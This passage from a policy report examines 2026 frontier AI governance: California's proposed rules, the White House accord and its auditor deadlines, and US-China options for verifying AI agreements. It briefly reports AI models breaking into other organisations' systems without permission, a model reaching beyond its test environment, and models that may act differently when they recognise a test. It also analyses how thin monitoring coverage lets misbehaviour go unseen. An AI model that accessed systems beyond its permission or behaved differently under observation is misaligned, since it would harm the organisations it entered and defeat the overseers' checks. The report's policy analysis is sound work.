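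Stricter rules are being considered less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, which is roughly the sequence that Singer and colleagues describe. But the main push for them came from an incident that the law did not require anyone to report. The recommendations would also leave the hardest decision, how much risk a developer may take, to the state instead of each company, but they do not say what the limit should be.

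## The White House accord of September 2026 and the hiring of auditors

While California moved towards stricter rules, the federal government asked AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. The companies promised to control their models, check that the controls work and bring in outside auditors, but the accord gives the auditors no standard to measure the controls against.

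### What led to the accord

Pressure had been building since July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta had also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment.

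Early that month an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Within days Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition, the profit motive and resistance from Trump as the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these figures and adds that local opposition to data centres had become a problem for Republicans, with the midterm elections five weeks away.

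Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House. He signed the accord, as did Sundar Pichai (Google), Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the Seoul pledges, did not sign the accord.

### Four layers of controls

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agrees to set up four layers:

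1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer wants) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
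3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work, receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they identify.

| Part of a standard | What the accord provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Companies that train and deploy frontier models | Which models are "frontier" |
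| Trigger | None, because the duties always apply | Which test result calls for stronger measures |
| Acceptable risk | No hacking "in unintended ways" | Any limit for other dangers |
| Safeguards | "Robust" internal controls | Which controls, and how robust |
| Evidence | Reports to a board committee | What the reports contain and who else sees them |
| Checking | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Who qualifies as an auditor |

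Three of the accord's four layers are about checking, which is the weakest part of most voluntary pledges. The accord gives much less detail on what the checkers should look for. The clause on hacking comes closest to a real limit, since a break-in at another company is a definite event that the victim can report. However, the accord specifies no consequences for violations.

Checking that a control is "operating as intended" is easier than it sounds. Suppose a company intends its monitoring software to review 1% of what its AI agents do, and the software does so. The control is operating as intended, even if an agent hacks into a bank in the 99% that goes unreviewed. To object that 1% is too little, the auditor would need a standard for how much monitoring is enough.

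### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC would be the natural agency to act if a company broke its word, because it can pursue businesses that deceive consumers. But it would be enforcing consumer law rather than the accord, and it would have to show that the company had misled people, which is harder when the company promised only to have "robust" controls.

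The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They set no date or condition for doing so. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times, but did not name any members.

### Auditors first, standards later

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. (SpaceX, another Musk company, took xAI's place on the list.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates that the White House published that evening:

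| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

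Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls the accord "nonbinding", but the deadlines are an improvement because an outsider can tell whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31.

Under the accord, companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need any standards for the controls the auditors will examine. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so it may have no record of compliance to review, and the companies only "aim" to hold that meeting. The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could meet all five commitments before its auditor had tested any controls.

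An auditor hired early can help by telling the company which records to keep. Companies in other industries also appoint financial auditors before the accounts are ready, but those auditors already have accounting standards to apply. An AI auditor hired before standards exist may be asked to help write them, and would later be judging its own work.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, raises a similar problem in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article for Fortune. She says that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the same firm helped design the controls. Schellman sells AI audits, and the accreditation she recommends would favour established firms like hers. But her main complaint is easy to confirm from the accord, which does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

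### What an audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, describes an audit as a third party verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. Compared with that description, the accord settles very little about the audit's criteria, the auditor's access and independence, or the level of assurance.

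An auditor could start on the first part before the minimum standards are due in January. If a company says in its safety framework that it tests whether every model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether it did. Illinois will require roughly this kind of check from 2028. The second part needs criteria from outside the company, but the January standards are "internal" ones.

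Outside criteria are possible to write. Desai mentions a new service that combines SOC 2, a long-established examination of a company's security controls, with a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests every three months. Such a certificate might show that a company's agents resist certain known attacks, but not that a model is too weak to help build a weapon, which nobody can yet measure well.

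The auditor also needs access, which the accord does not promise. Desai wants evaluators to have enough evidence and the freedom to report unfavourable findings. Who selects the evidence matters too, because an auditor given 10,000 activity logs chosen by the company may learn less than one who can pick 100 at random.

Even with confidential data from Anthropic, METR could not determine whether the company's models had crossed its threshold for AI research. An evaluator embedded in a company for months could watch tests as they happen instead of relying on the company's account of them, which would make it harder to hide a weak test. But an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill for access may hesitate to embarrass it.

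Independence is hard to guarantee when the company chooses and pays the auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so US law bars audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit and requires the lead partners to rotate. The EU's code also requires outside evaluators to be financially independent of the developer. The accord uses the word "independent" but sets none of these conditions. Desai proposes that assessors disclose commercial relationships before the work begins and submit to an outside review of its quality.

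The last requirement is a stated level of assurance, meaning how confident the reader of an audit report can be in its conclusion. Suppose an auditor picks 60 of a company's agent sessions at random and finds that the monitoring worked in every one. If the monitoring really failed in 5% of sessions, the chance of picking 60 good ones would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. But a company that runs 100,000 sessions a day could still have nearly 5,000 unmonitored sessions among them. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, an audit would need about 3,000 sessions. Either audit could end with the sentence "We found no failures", so a reader needs to know how many sessions the auditor checked.

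Under the accord, a company could buy the cheapest kind of audit and describe it to customers in the same words as a rival that bought the most thorough. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this with four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

A thorough audit also takes time, because the auditor has to observe controls over a period to judge whether they keep working. If the controls meet the new standards on 31 January and the auditor observes them for six months, the evidence will be complete at the end of July. By then the company may have replaced the models it was using when the audit began.

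### A standards body run by the industry

Another organisation may supply some of the missing criteria. Five days before the accord, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), later reports said it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

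That would fill two of the accord's largest gaps, but perhaps too late for the first audits. Companies have to hire auditors by 31 December, and the body meant to certify them might not exist by then.

The model for the plan is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, fines them and can expel them. These powers depend on the law, which requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong, so an expelled firm loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

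The AI body would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers are still undecided. If membership is voluntary, a company facing a penalty could leave and keep selling its models. Leaving would cause some embarrassment and might drive away customers who insist on certified suppliers, but it would do the company much less harm than losing the right to trade.

The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. That version stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

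### The government's unpublished framework

The administration created one testing arrangement of its own. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order specifies that this is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

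Officials went through the framework with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August but would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism or something else. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy too. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

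Although the framework is secret, it might still contain precise tests and limits known to the companies that took part. Some of the tests may be too dangerous to publish, but that doesn't explain why the public can't know which companies are covered, how long the tests last or what happens to a model that fails.

The government has also acted more forcefully than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. If so, the public cannot see the conditions for getting a licence.

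### Whose interests the vagueness serves

The accord is the best evidence so far that standards stay vague because vagueness suits the people who write them. Immature science could excuse the lack of a limit on biological risk, but not the lack of a rule on conflicts of interest, because the auditing profession has spent decades developing such rules, as Desai points out.

The accord and its December deadlines leave unanswered four questions about outside testing that were already three years old. Executives signed the accord on the day of a lunch, but haste only partly excuses these gaps. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary pledges that included third-party testing of AI systems before release. Michigan Public (2023) reported that there was no clear outline of who the third parties would be or how they would be chosen. Seamans, a management professor at New York University,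 asked which outsiders would do the testing, whether the government would certify them, what criteria they would use and how long it would take.

The companies had money at stake. On the day of the signing, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a leaked prospectus described Anthropic's path to a valuation above $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An exact safety limit could delay a product that such a valuation depends on, while a promise of "robust" controls reassures customers without risking a delay.

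The same prospectus warned investors that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a strong reason to be frank in a prospectus because investors can sue over misleading omissions, whereas the accord gives nobody a similar right.

The administration had its own reasons to want light terms. Trump treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy and opposes federal legislation on AI. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The industry is also a source of campaign money. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the donation affected the wording, and Trump would probably have wanted a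 light agreement anyway because he already opposed regulation.

The explanation that companies simply wanted vague rules does not fully fit what they did around the time of the accord. Three of them wanted a standards body with federal oversight and could not get it. OpenAI had asked California for a stricter law in August, and Anthropic paused its releases of new advanced models in November, which must have cost it revenue.

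They may, however, want firm rules only if their rivals have to follow them. A company that accepts a strict limit alone loses customers to the others, whereas a limit for everyone costs each company much less. Large companies can also afford audits that would strain a small competitor, a problem Desai also raises. On this view, each company ranks binding rules for all first, vague rules for all second, and exact rules for itself alone last. Without a government willing to bind everyone, the companies end up with vague rules, even if most of them would like something better.

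Vague rules give companies more freedom, but they also give officials more power, because a published limit would bind both. With no published criteria, the government could force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June without showing that they had failed a stated test, and it could restore them without explaining what had changed.

### The case for the accord

The signatories presented the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Amodei, who wants much stronger measures, used the same word. The text commits the companies to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

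Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. METR's difficulties at Anthropic show that this is partly true, but METR's staff still learned a good deal, and the accord relies on outsiders for its third layer.

Speed is a stronger argument for the accord. The companies went from signing a page of promises to accepting deadlines in just over nine weeks. Congress had reached an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. A detailed statute based on that report might already need replacing. The realistic alternative to the accord in September was therefore probably no federal action.

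Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, rejected that approach. Duball quotes him saying that "the only way" to reduce the harms is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The accord rules out none of these, but it could weaken the case for them if politicians treat the problem as solved.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard. Londono adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

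The promises would change something if the companies kept them. The accord's second layer requires something close to internal audit, and seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for that. A weak agreement can fairly be called "a start" if something follows it. In 2023 Jeff Zients, then President Biden's chief of staff, also called that year's pledges "a good start, but it's just a start".

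## A US-China agreement and what each side could check

One argument against strict American rules for frontier AI is that Chinese developers would keep building without such rules. When an interviewer asked whether the United States might pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to illustrate the "assurance dilemma", in which two rivals might both gain from an agreement but neither can be sure the other will keep it. The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, but their governments' written statements contain no rule for AI developers.

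### Three meetings, two sets of accounts

A few days after Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, a Chinese spokesperson announced that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that the AI talks were now being coordinated mainly by trade negotiators, and predicts that the talks will lean towards trade matters such as export controls.

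When Xi visited Washington in September, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). However, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials had just held a first round of talks. Economic officials meeting in New York had also discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

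At the end of the visit, the US and China promised to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes these promises from both governments' statements. The two passages nearly match, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese text had "AI". Neither defines an incident or requires a government to report one. That could matter soon, because even California and the EU disagree about whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face has to be reported.

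The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differed. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese column below comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

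| Subject | American account of Shenzhen | Chinese account of Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | The two countries need some | No mention |
| Military AI | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | No mention |
| AI in general | Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation | The two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

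The warning about innovation is from Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how keeping humans in charge would work.

All this covers very little of the six parts of a standard. An outsider could check whether the delegations met and whether the incident channel exists. No text specifies which models the guardrails would cover, what would trigger them, how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards a developer needs.

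### From a goal to a claim someone can check

Five days after Shenzhen, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers published a paper on how the two countries could check each other's promises. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, start from the problem of turning a broad goal into a concrete claim that somebody can test. Xi's goal that AI should remain under human control might go through these steps:

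1. The goal: AI always remains under human control.
2. A rule that serves it: no company may run a model in a large data centre until the model has passed an agreed set of tests.
3. A claim about one place: every chip in this data centre is running a model from the approved list.
4. The evidence: records of what the chips computed, which the other country can compare with the list.

A foreign inspector could plausibly check the third line but not the first. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, includes a claim very similar to the third line among its examples, along with the claim that training is following agreed code and data.

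If the agreed tests are poor, though, a country could honestly prove the third line while running a model that nobody controls. Someone also has to choose which claim to check. Amodo points out that some tools can check only one kind of claim, so its engineers need governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most.

### Inspectors, proofs and taps

Shih and colleagues distinguish what they consider three complementary approaches to checking such claims. The oversight-based approach relies on people and institutions, the proof-based approach on mathematics, and the infrastructure-based approach on equipment built into the data centre.

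The oldest kind of oversight is inspection, in which a team from the other country visits a declared data centre, counts the chips, compares serial numbers with purchase records and interviews staff. The team learns how much computing power the site has, but not what the chips were used for last month. Inspection needs little new equipment. The main difficulty is political, because a government has to let foreigners into a sensitive building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with preparation, checking large-scale AI development need not be harder than what arms inspectors have already managed. The preparation includes secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private data.

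Employees can also help check compliance. The UN brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections among the available mechanisms, since staff can confirm or contradict their employer's claims. It also says that developers' self-reports are no substitute for outside checks. Governments would then have to decide who counts as an independent checker, as companies would under the White House accord.

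A proof-based check would let one country verify a fact about a model developed in the other without seeing the model's weights. The developer first hands over a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that would change if anyone altered them. It then runs an agreed test and produces a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint gave the reported result, which the other country can check. Lawfare describes this family of techniques as a possible way for the United States and China to verify a treaty without giving up secrets.

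Opinions differ on how ready these proofs are. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, says that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats such "zero-knowledge" proofs as a backup to use if they mature. Both views can be right, because the mathematics works but producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it is about. This is a serious obstacle for the largest models. A proof about one model also reveals nothing about a second model that the developer never mentioned.

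*A system overview* mainly proposes using devices called network taps to copy the data passing between machines in a data centre. The developer commits to a record of this data and cannot alter it afterwards. Inspectors pick entries at random, and a sealed, offline computer re-runs the work they record and compares the results, releasing only the verdict. Inspectors could use this design to distinguish training from ordinary use and confirm that a company runs only approved models.

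As in a company audit, inspectors can limit their work by checking a random sample. If forbidden work takes up one chip-hour in every 1,000, checking about 3,000 random chip-hours gives them a 95% chance of catching it. A data centre with 290,000 chips performs 3,000 chip-hours of computing in about 37 seconds. The 95% figure holds only if the taps cover every machine, and sampling would not detect work at a second, undeclared data centre.

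Installing the equipment need not be prohibitively expensive either. If eight chips share a server and monitoring costs $10,000 per server (an assumption, since nobody sells such a system at scale), equipping 290,000 chips would cost about $360 million. The chips alone would cost $8.7 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. Designing devices that both governments trust would be harder than paying to install them.

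| Approach | Example | What the other side learns | Maturity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors in a data centre | How many chips there are, and some unintended secrets | Long used in arms control | Political access |
| Proof | A mathematical proof of a test result | The result only | Works for small calculations | Extra computing |
| Infrastructure | Network taps and random re-runs | Whether the work matched the declaration | Designed, not yet in place at scale | Trusted equipment at every site |

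### One rule that leaves traces and one that doesn't

These tools are much better suited to some rules than others. Suppose the two governments agree that nobody may start a training run above 10²⁷ operations without prior testing. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), it needs

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 chips

The chips would draw about 400 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, which is more than 300,000 American homes use. A developer would have to buy the chips, put up the buildings and find the electricity, and each of those steps leaves evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect large unauthorised runs and data centres. Some need no cooperation from the suspected country, while others need its permission or rules about the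 chips themselves.

Satellite images can show where the building is, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To learn that, the other country needs access to the site or monitoring equipment in it. A developer willing to wait nearly three years for the model could also use fewer chips. Over 1,000 days, the same run needs only 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts, which is much easier to overlook.

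"Prior testing" also needs a clearer definition. The new model doesn't exist before the training run, so testers would have to examine an earlier model or the developer's precautions. Inspectors could confirm that the tests took place, but the governments would still have to agree on which tests to require and what counts as passing.

Suppose instead that the US and China agree that nobody may deploy a model with unsafe goals. This rule is much closer to what people fear, but it gives inspectors almost nothing to check. A model with unsafe goals has the same kind of weights as a safe one, runs on the same chips and uses the same electricity. Even an inspector with every file couldn't confirm that a model complied, because there is no accepted test for whether a model's goals are safe.

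| | No untested run above 10²⁷ operations | No model with unsafe goals |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Chips, buildings and electricity | Nothing |
| What full access would show | How much computing the run used | The weights, which nobody can reliably read for goals |
| What the tools could confirm | That a declared run stayed under the limit | That a model passed a test of unknown value |
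| Connection with the danger | Loose | Direct |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) openly accepts this trade-off. It suggests that countries might ideally approve a dangerous project only after seeing a safety case. But it considers the understanding of AI safety too underdeveloped for that, so it uses compute thresholds as a proxy.

### A limit that would have to keep falling

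The proxy gets worse every year as better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a dangerous ability. If an ability needs 10²⁷ operations today and the requirement falls to a third each year, the rate Anthropic used in its example of normal progress, it will need about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
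| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |

A limit fixed at 10²⁷ would miss the ability from the first year on. If the governments lowered the limit to keep up, within three years they would be checking every site with 11,000 or more chips, which many more companies can afford. Faster chips would reduce the number of chips needed further. A limit on training might also miss improvements that developers make afterwards.

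The limit could still be useful for a while. New abilities will often appear first in the largest runs, so a rule covering those runs would catch the first dangerous model, even if it missed smaller runs that reproduced the same abilities three years later. That would give governments time, but the time would help only if someone used it to prepare.

An agreement could also use chips to check compliance without using compute as the limit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect hardware to stay useful for checking however AI methods develop, because developers need specialised chips both to train models and to run them. If somebody invented a good test for dangerous goals, equipment on the chips could confirm that a company was running only models that had passed it.

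### What could be verified, and by when

Harack and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, set out to find which agreements would be verifiable even if things went badly. They therefore assumed that:

- developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency
- better methods may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work
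- future treaties may have to cover even those secret uses.

Even so, they found that many agreements are verifiable without speculative technology.

| Agreement | If implemented today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
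| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fourth row matters most for frontier AI because it would cover both developing models and running them. One scheme needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a neutral data centre, inspected by both sides, where they can run checks on confidential data. The optimistic "yes" depends on governments making the effort. It also means only that one country could check whether another was following the rules, not that anyone knows which rules would make AI safe.

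The governments' choice of topics in 2026 looks odd next to this table. The September dialogue resembles the first row, which is feasible now. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen is close to the last row, which is the hardest to verify because a drone strike looks the same from outside whether a person or a machine approved it.

### Secrets, and proving that something did not happen

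Harack and colleagues describe a conflict between transparency and security as the central political problem for some of these agreements. A country has to reveal information to show that it is following a rule, and it may believe that doing so makes it weaker. Records that prove a data centre trained no forbidden model might also reveal which codes an intelligence agency was trying to break. Chinese officials would also worry that a full list of China's chips would show Washington how well its export controls were working.

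With monitoring equipment, this conflict becomes one over whether the equipment can be trusted. The inspected country fears that a device will secretly leak its data, while the inspecting country fears that the device will always report good behaviour. Neither will trust a device that the other built alone. They could design the devices together, make more than they need, and let each side take apart a few at random. That is feasible, but it takes time and a lot of cooperation between engineers whose governments restrict their contact.

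It is also much harder to prove that something did not happen than that it did. A country can prove that it tested a model by showing the test. To prove that it trained no forbidden model, it has to account for nearly every chip it owns. Suppose it has 5 million chips of the kind in the earlier example:

| Chips the inspectors can account for | Chips left over | Time those would need for a run of 10²⁷ operations |
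|---|---|---|
| 95% | 250,000 | 4 months |
| 99% | 50,000 | 19 months |
| 99.9% | 5,000 | 16 years |

Accounting for 95% of the chips would prove almost nothing. Accounting for 99% looks reasonable, because a secret project using the missing 1% would take a year and a half and might be discovered. But if better methods cut the compute requirement to a twenty-seventh over three years, as in the example above, the same 1% could finish in three weeks. Missing chips would not prove bad faith, since some will have broken and others will be in storage or wrongly recorded. The governments would therefore need to agree in advance on how many missing chips justify an accusation.

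### The view from China

Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the Chinese government sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while the US government is little reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider can verify. Dong complains that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy, and that access to Anthropic's Mythos depended more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records.

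This suspicion is hard to dispel because the US administration tests frontier models under criteria it won't publish, so nobody in Beijing can confirm that the criteria are about safety. The US could complain in turn that the Chinese developer Zhipu had signed the Seoul pledges but had not published a safety framework when METR compiled its list.

Each side has also dismissed warnings about AI as a ploy to help the other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump called existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead.

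Dong argues that AI safety, like Cold War arms control, can start with verification and let trust come later, if outside parties run repeatable tests before a model's release and systems keep tamper-evident records afterwards. Dong wants Chinese, American and other scientists to work out together which abilities to test and what evidence to require. A jointly written test would belong to neither country, so it would address the complaint about American standards better than any device could.

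Dong expects the placement of red lines to remain politically contentious even with verification. Because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, a single certificate is not enough and checking has to be continuous.

### Is verification the real obstacle?

Many people would explain the limited results of 2026 by saying that neither country can rely on a promise it cannot check. On this view, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be safer if both slowed down, but each fears slowing down alone, so neither does. Verification can break the deadlock. Harack and colleagues cite late Cold War methods for verifying missiles, which made possible the 1987 treaty eliminating a class of American and Soviet missiles.

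This explanation is convincing for a strict limit on development. The possible gain from cheating is enormous, and Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computation can't be verified today. A careful government would hesitate to sign such an agreement even if it sincerely wanted the limit.

That explanation doesn't account well for the smaller steps the two governments also failed to take. They could have defined an "incident", or promised to tell each other within 72 hours when an AI agent from one country breaks into a system in the other. The victim could often check whether the warning came. They could also have named a few tests for developers in both countries to run and report. None of these steps requires monitoring chips, and most would reveal little that a rival could use.

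Carnegie Endowment research (2026) identifies two benefits of talks between the US and China: safer systems in both countries, and better knowledge of which safety practices the other side follows. Exchanging published safety frameworks would immediately help with the second. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for a "habit of talking" before an emergency, which requires no verification.

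Governments have also signed arms control agreements without a good way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Weak verification did not prevent the agreement, but it may have made cheating easier. A fair objection is that the United States had already given up its biological weapons and thought it was losing little, whereas the US and Chinese governments now see AI as decisive. This suggests that governments demand strong verification mainly when they expect to lose a lot if the other side cheats.

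An American-Soviet agreement of the same year limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then added warheads. A limit on training compute could fail in the same way if developers stayed under it but improved their models by other means. The launcher limit was still of some use because it capped one part of the arms race and got the two sides used to counting each other's weapons.

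Trump's own statements point to a simpler cause. Before the September summit he wanted to leave AI where it was, and in Shenzhen he warned against regulation. Perfect monitoring would not have changed either position. Xi asked for coordination but, in the Chinese account, proposed no rule binding Chinese companies. Rivalry makes promises hard to check, and it also gives each government a reason not to want its own developers bound.

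Companies such as Amodo don't know which claims their tools should check because governments haven't chosen rules, and governments can cite the missing tools as a reason not to choose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps once governments are willing. If the five years that Harack and colleagues allow is about right, two governments that began paying for the equipment now could check compliance with a rule on data centres by around 2031.

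## Proposals to set fixed limits now

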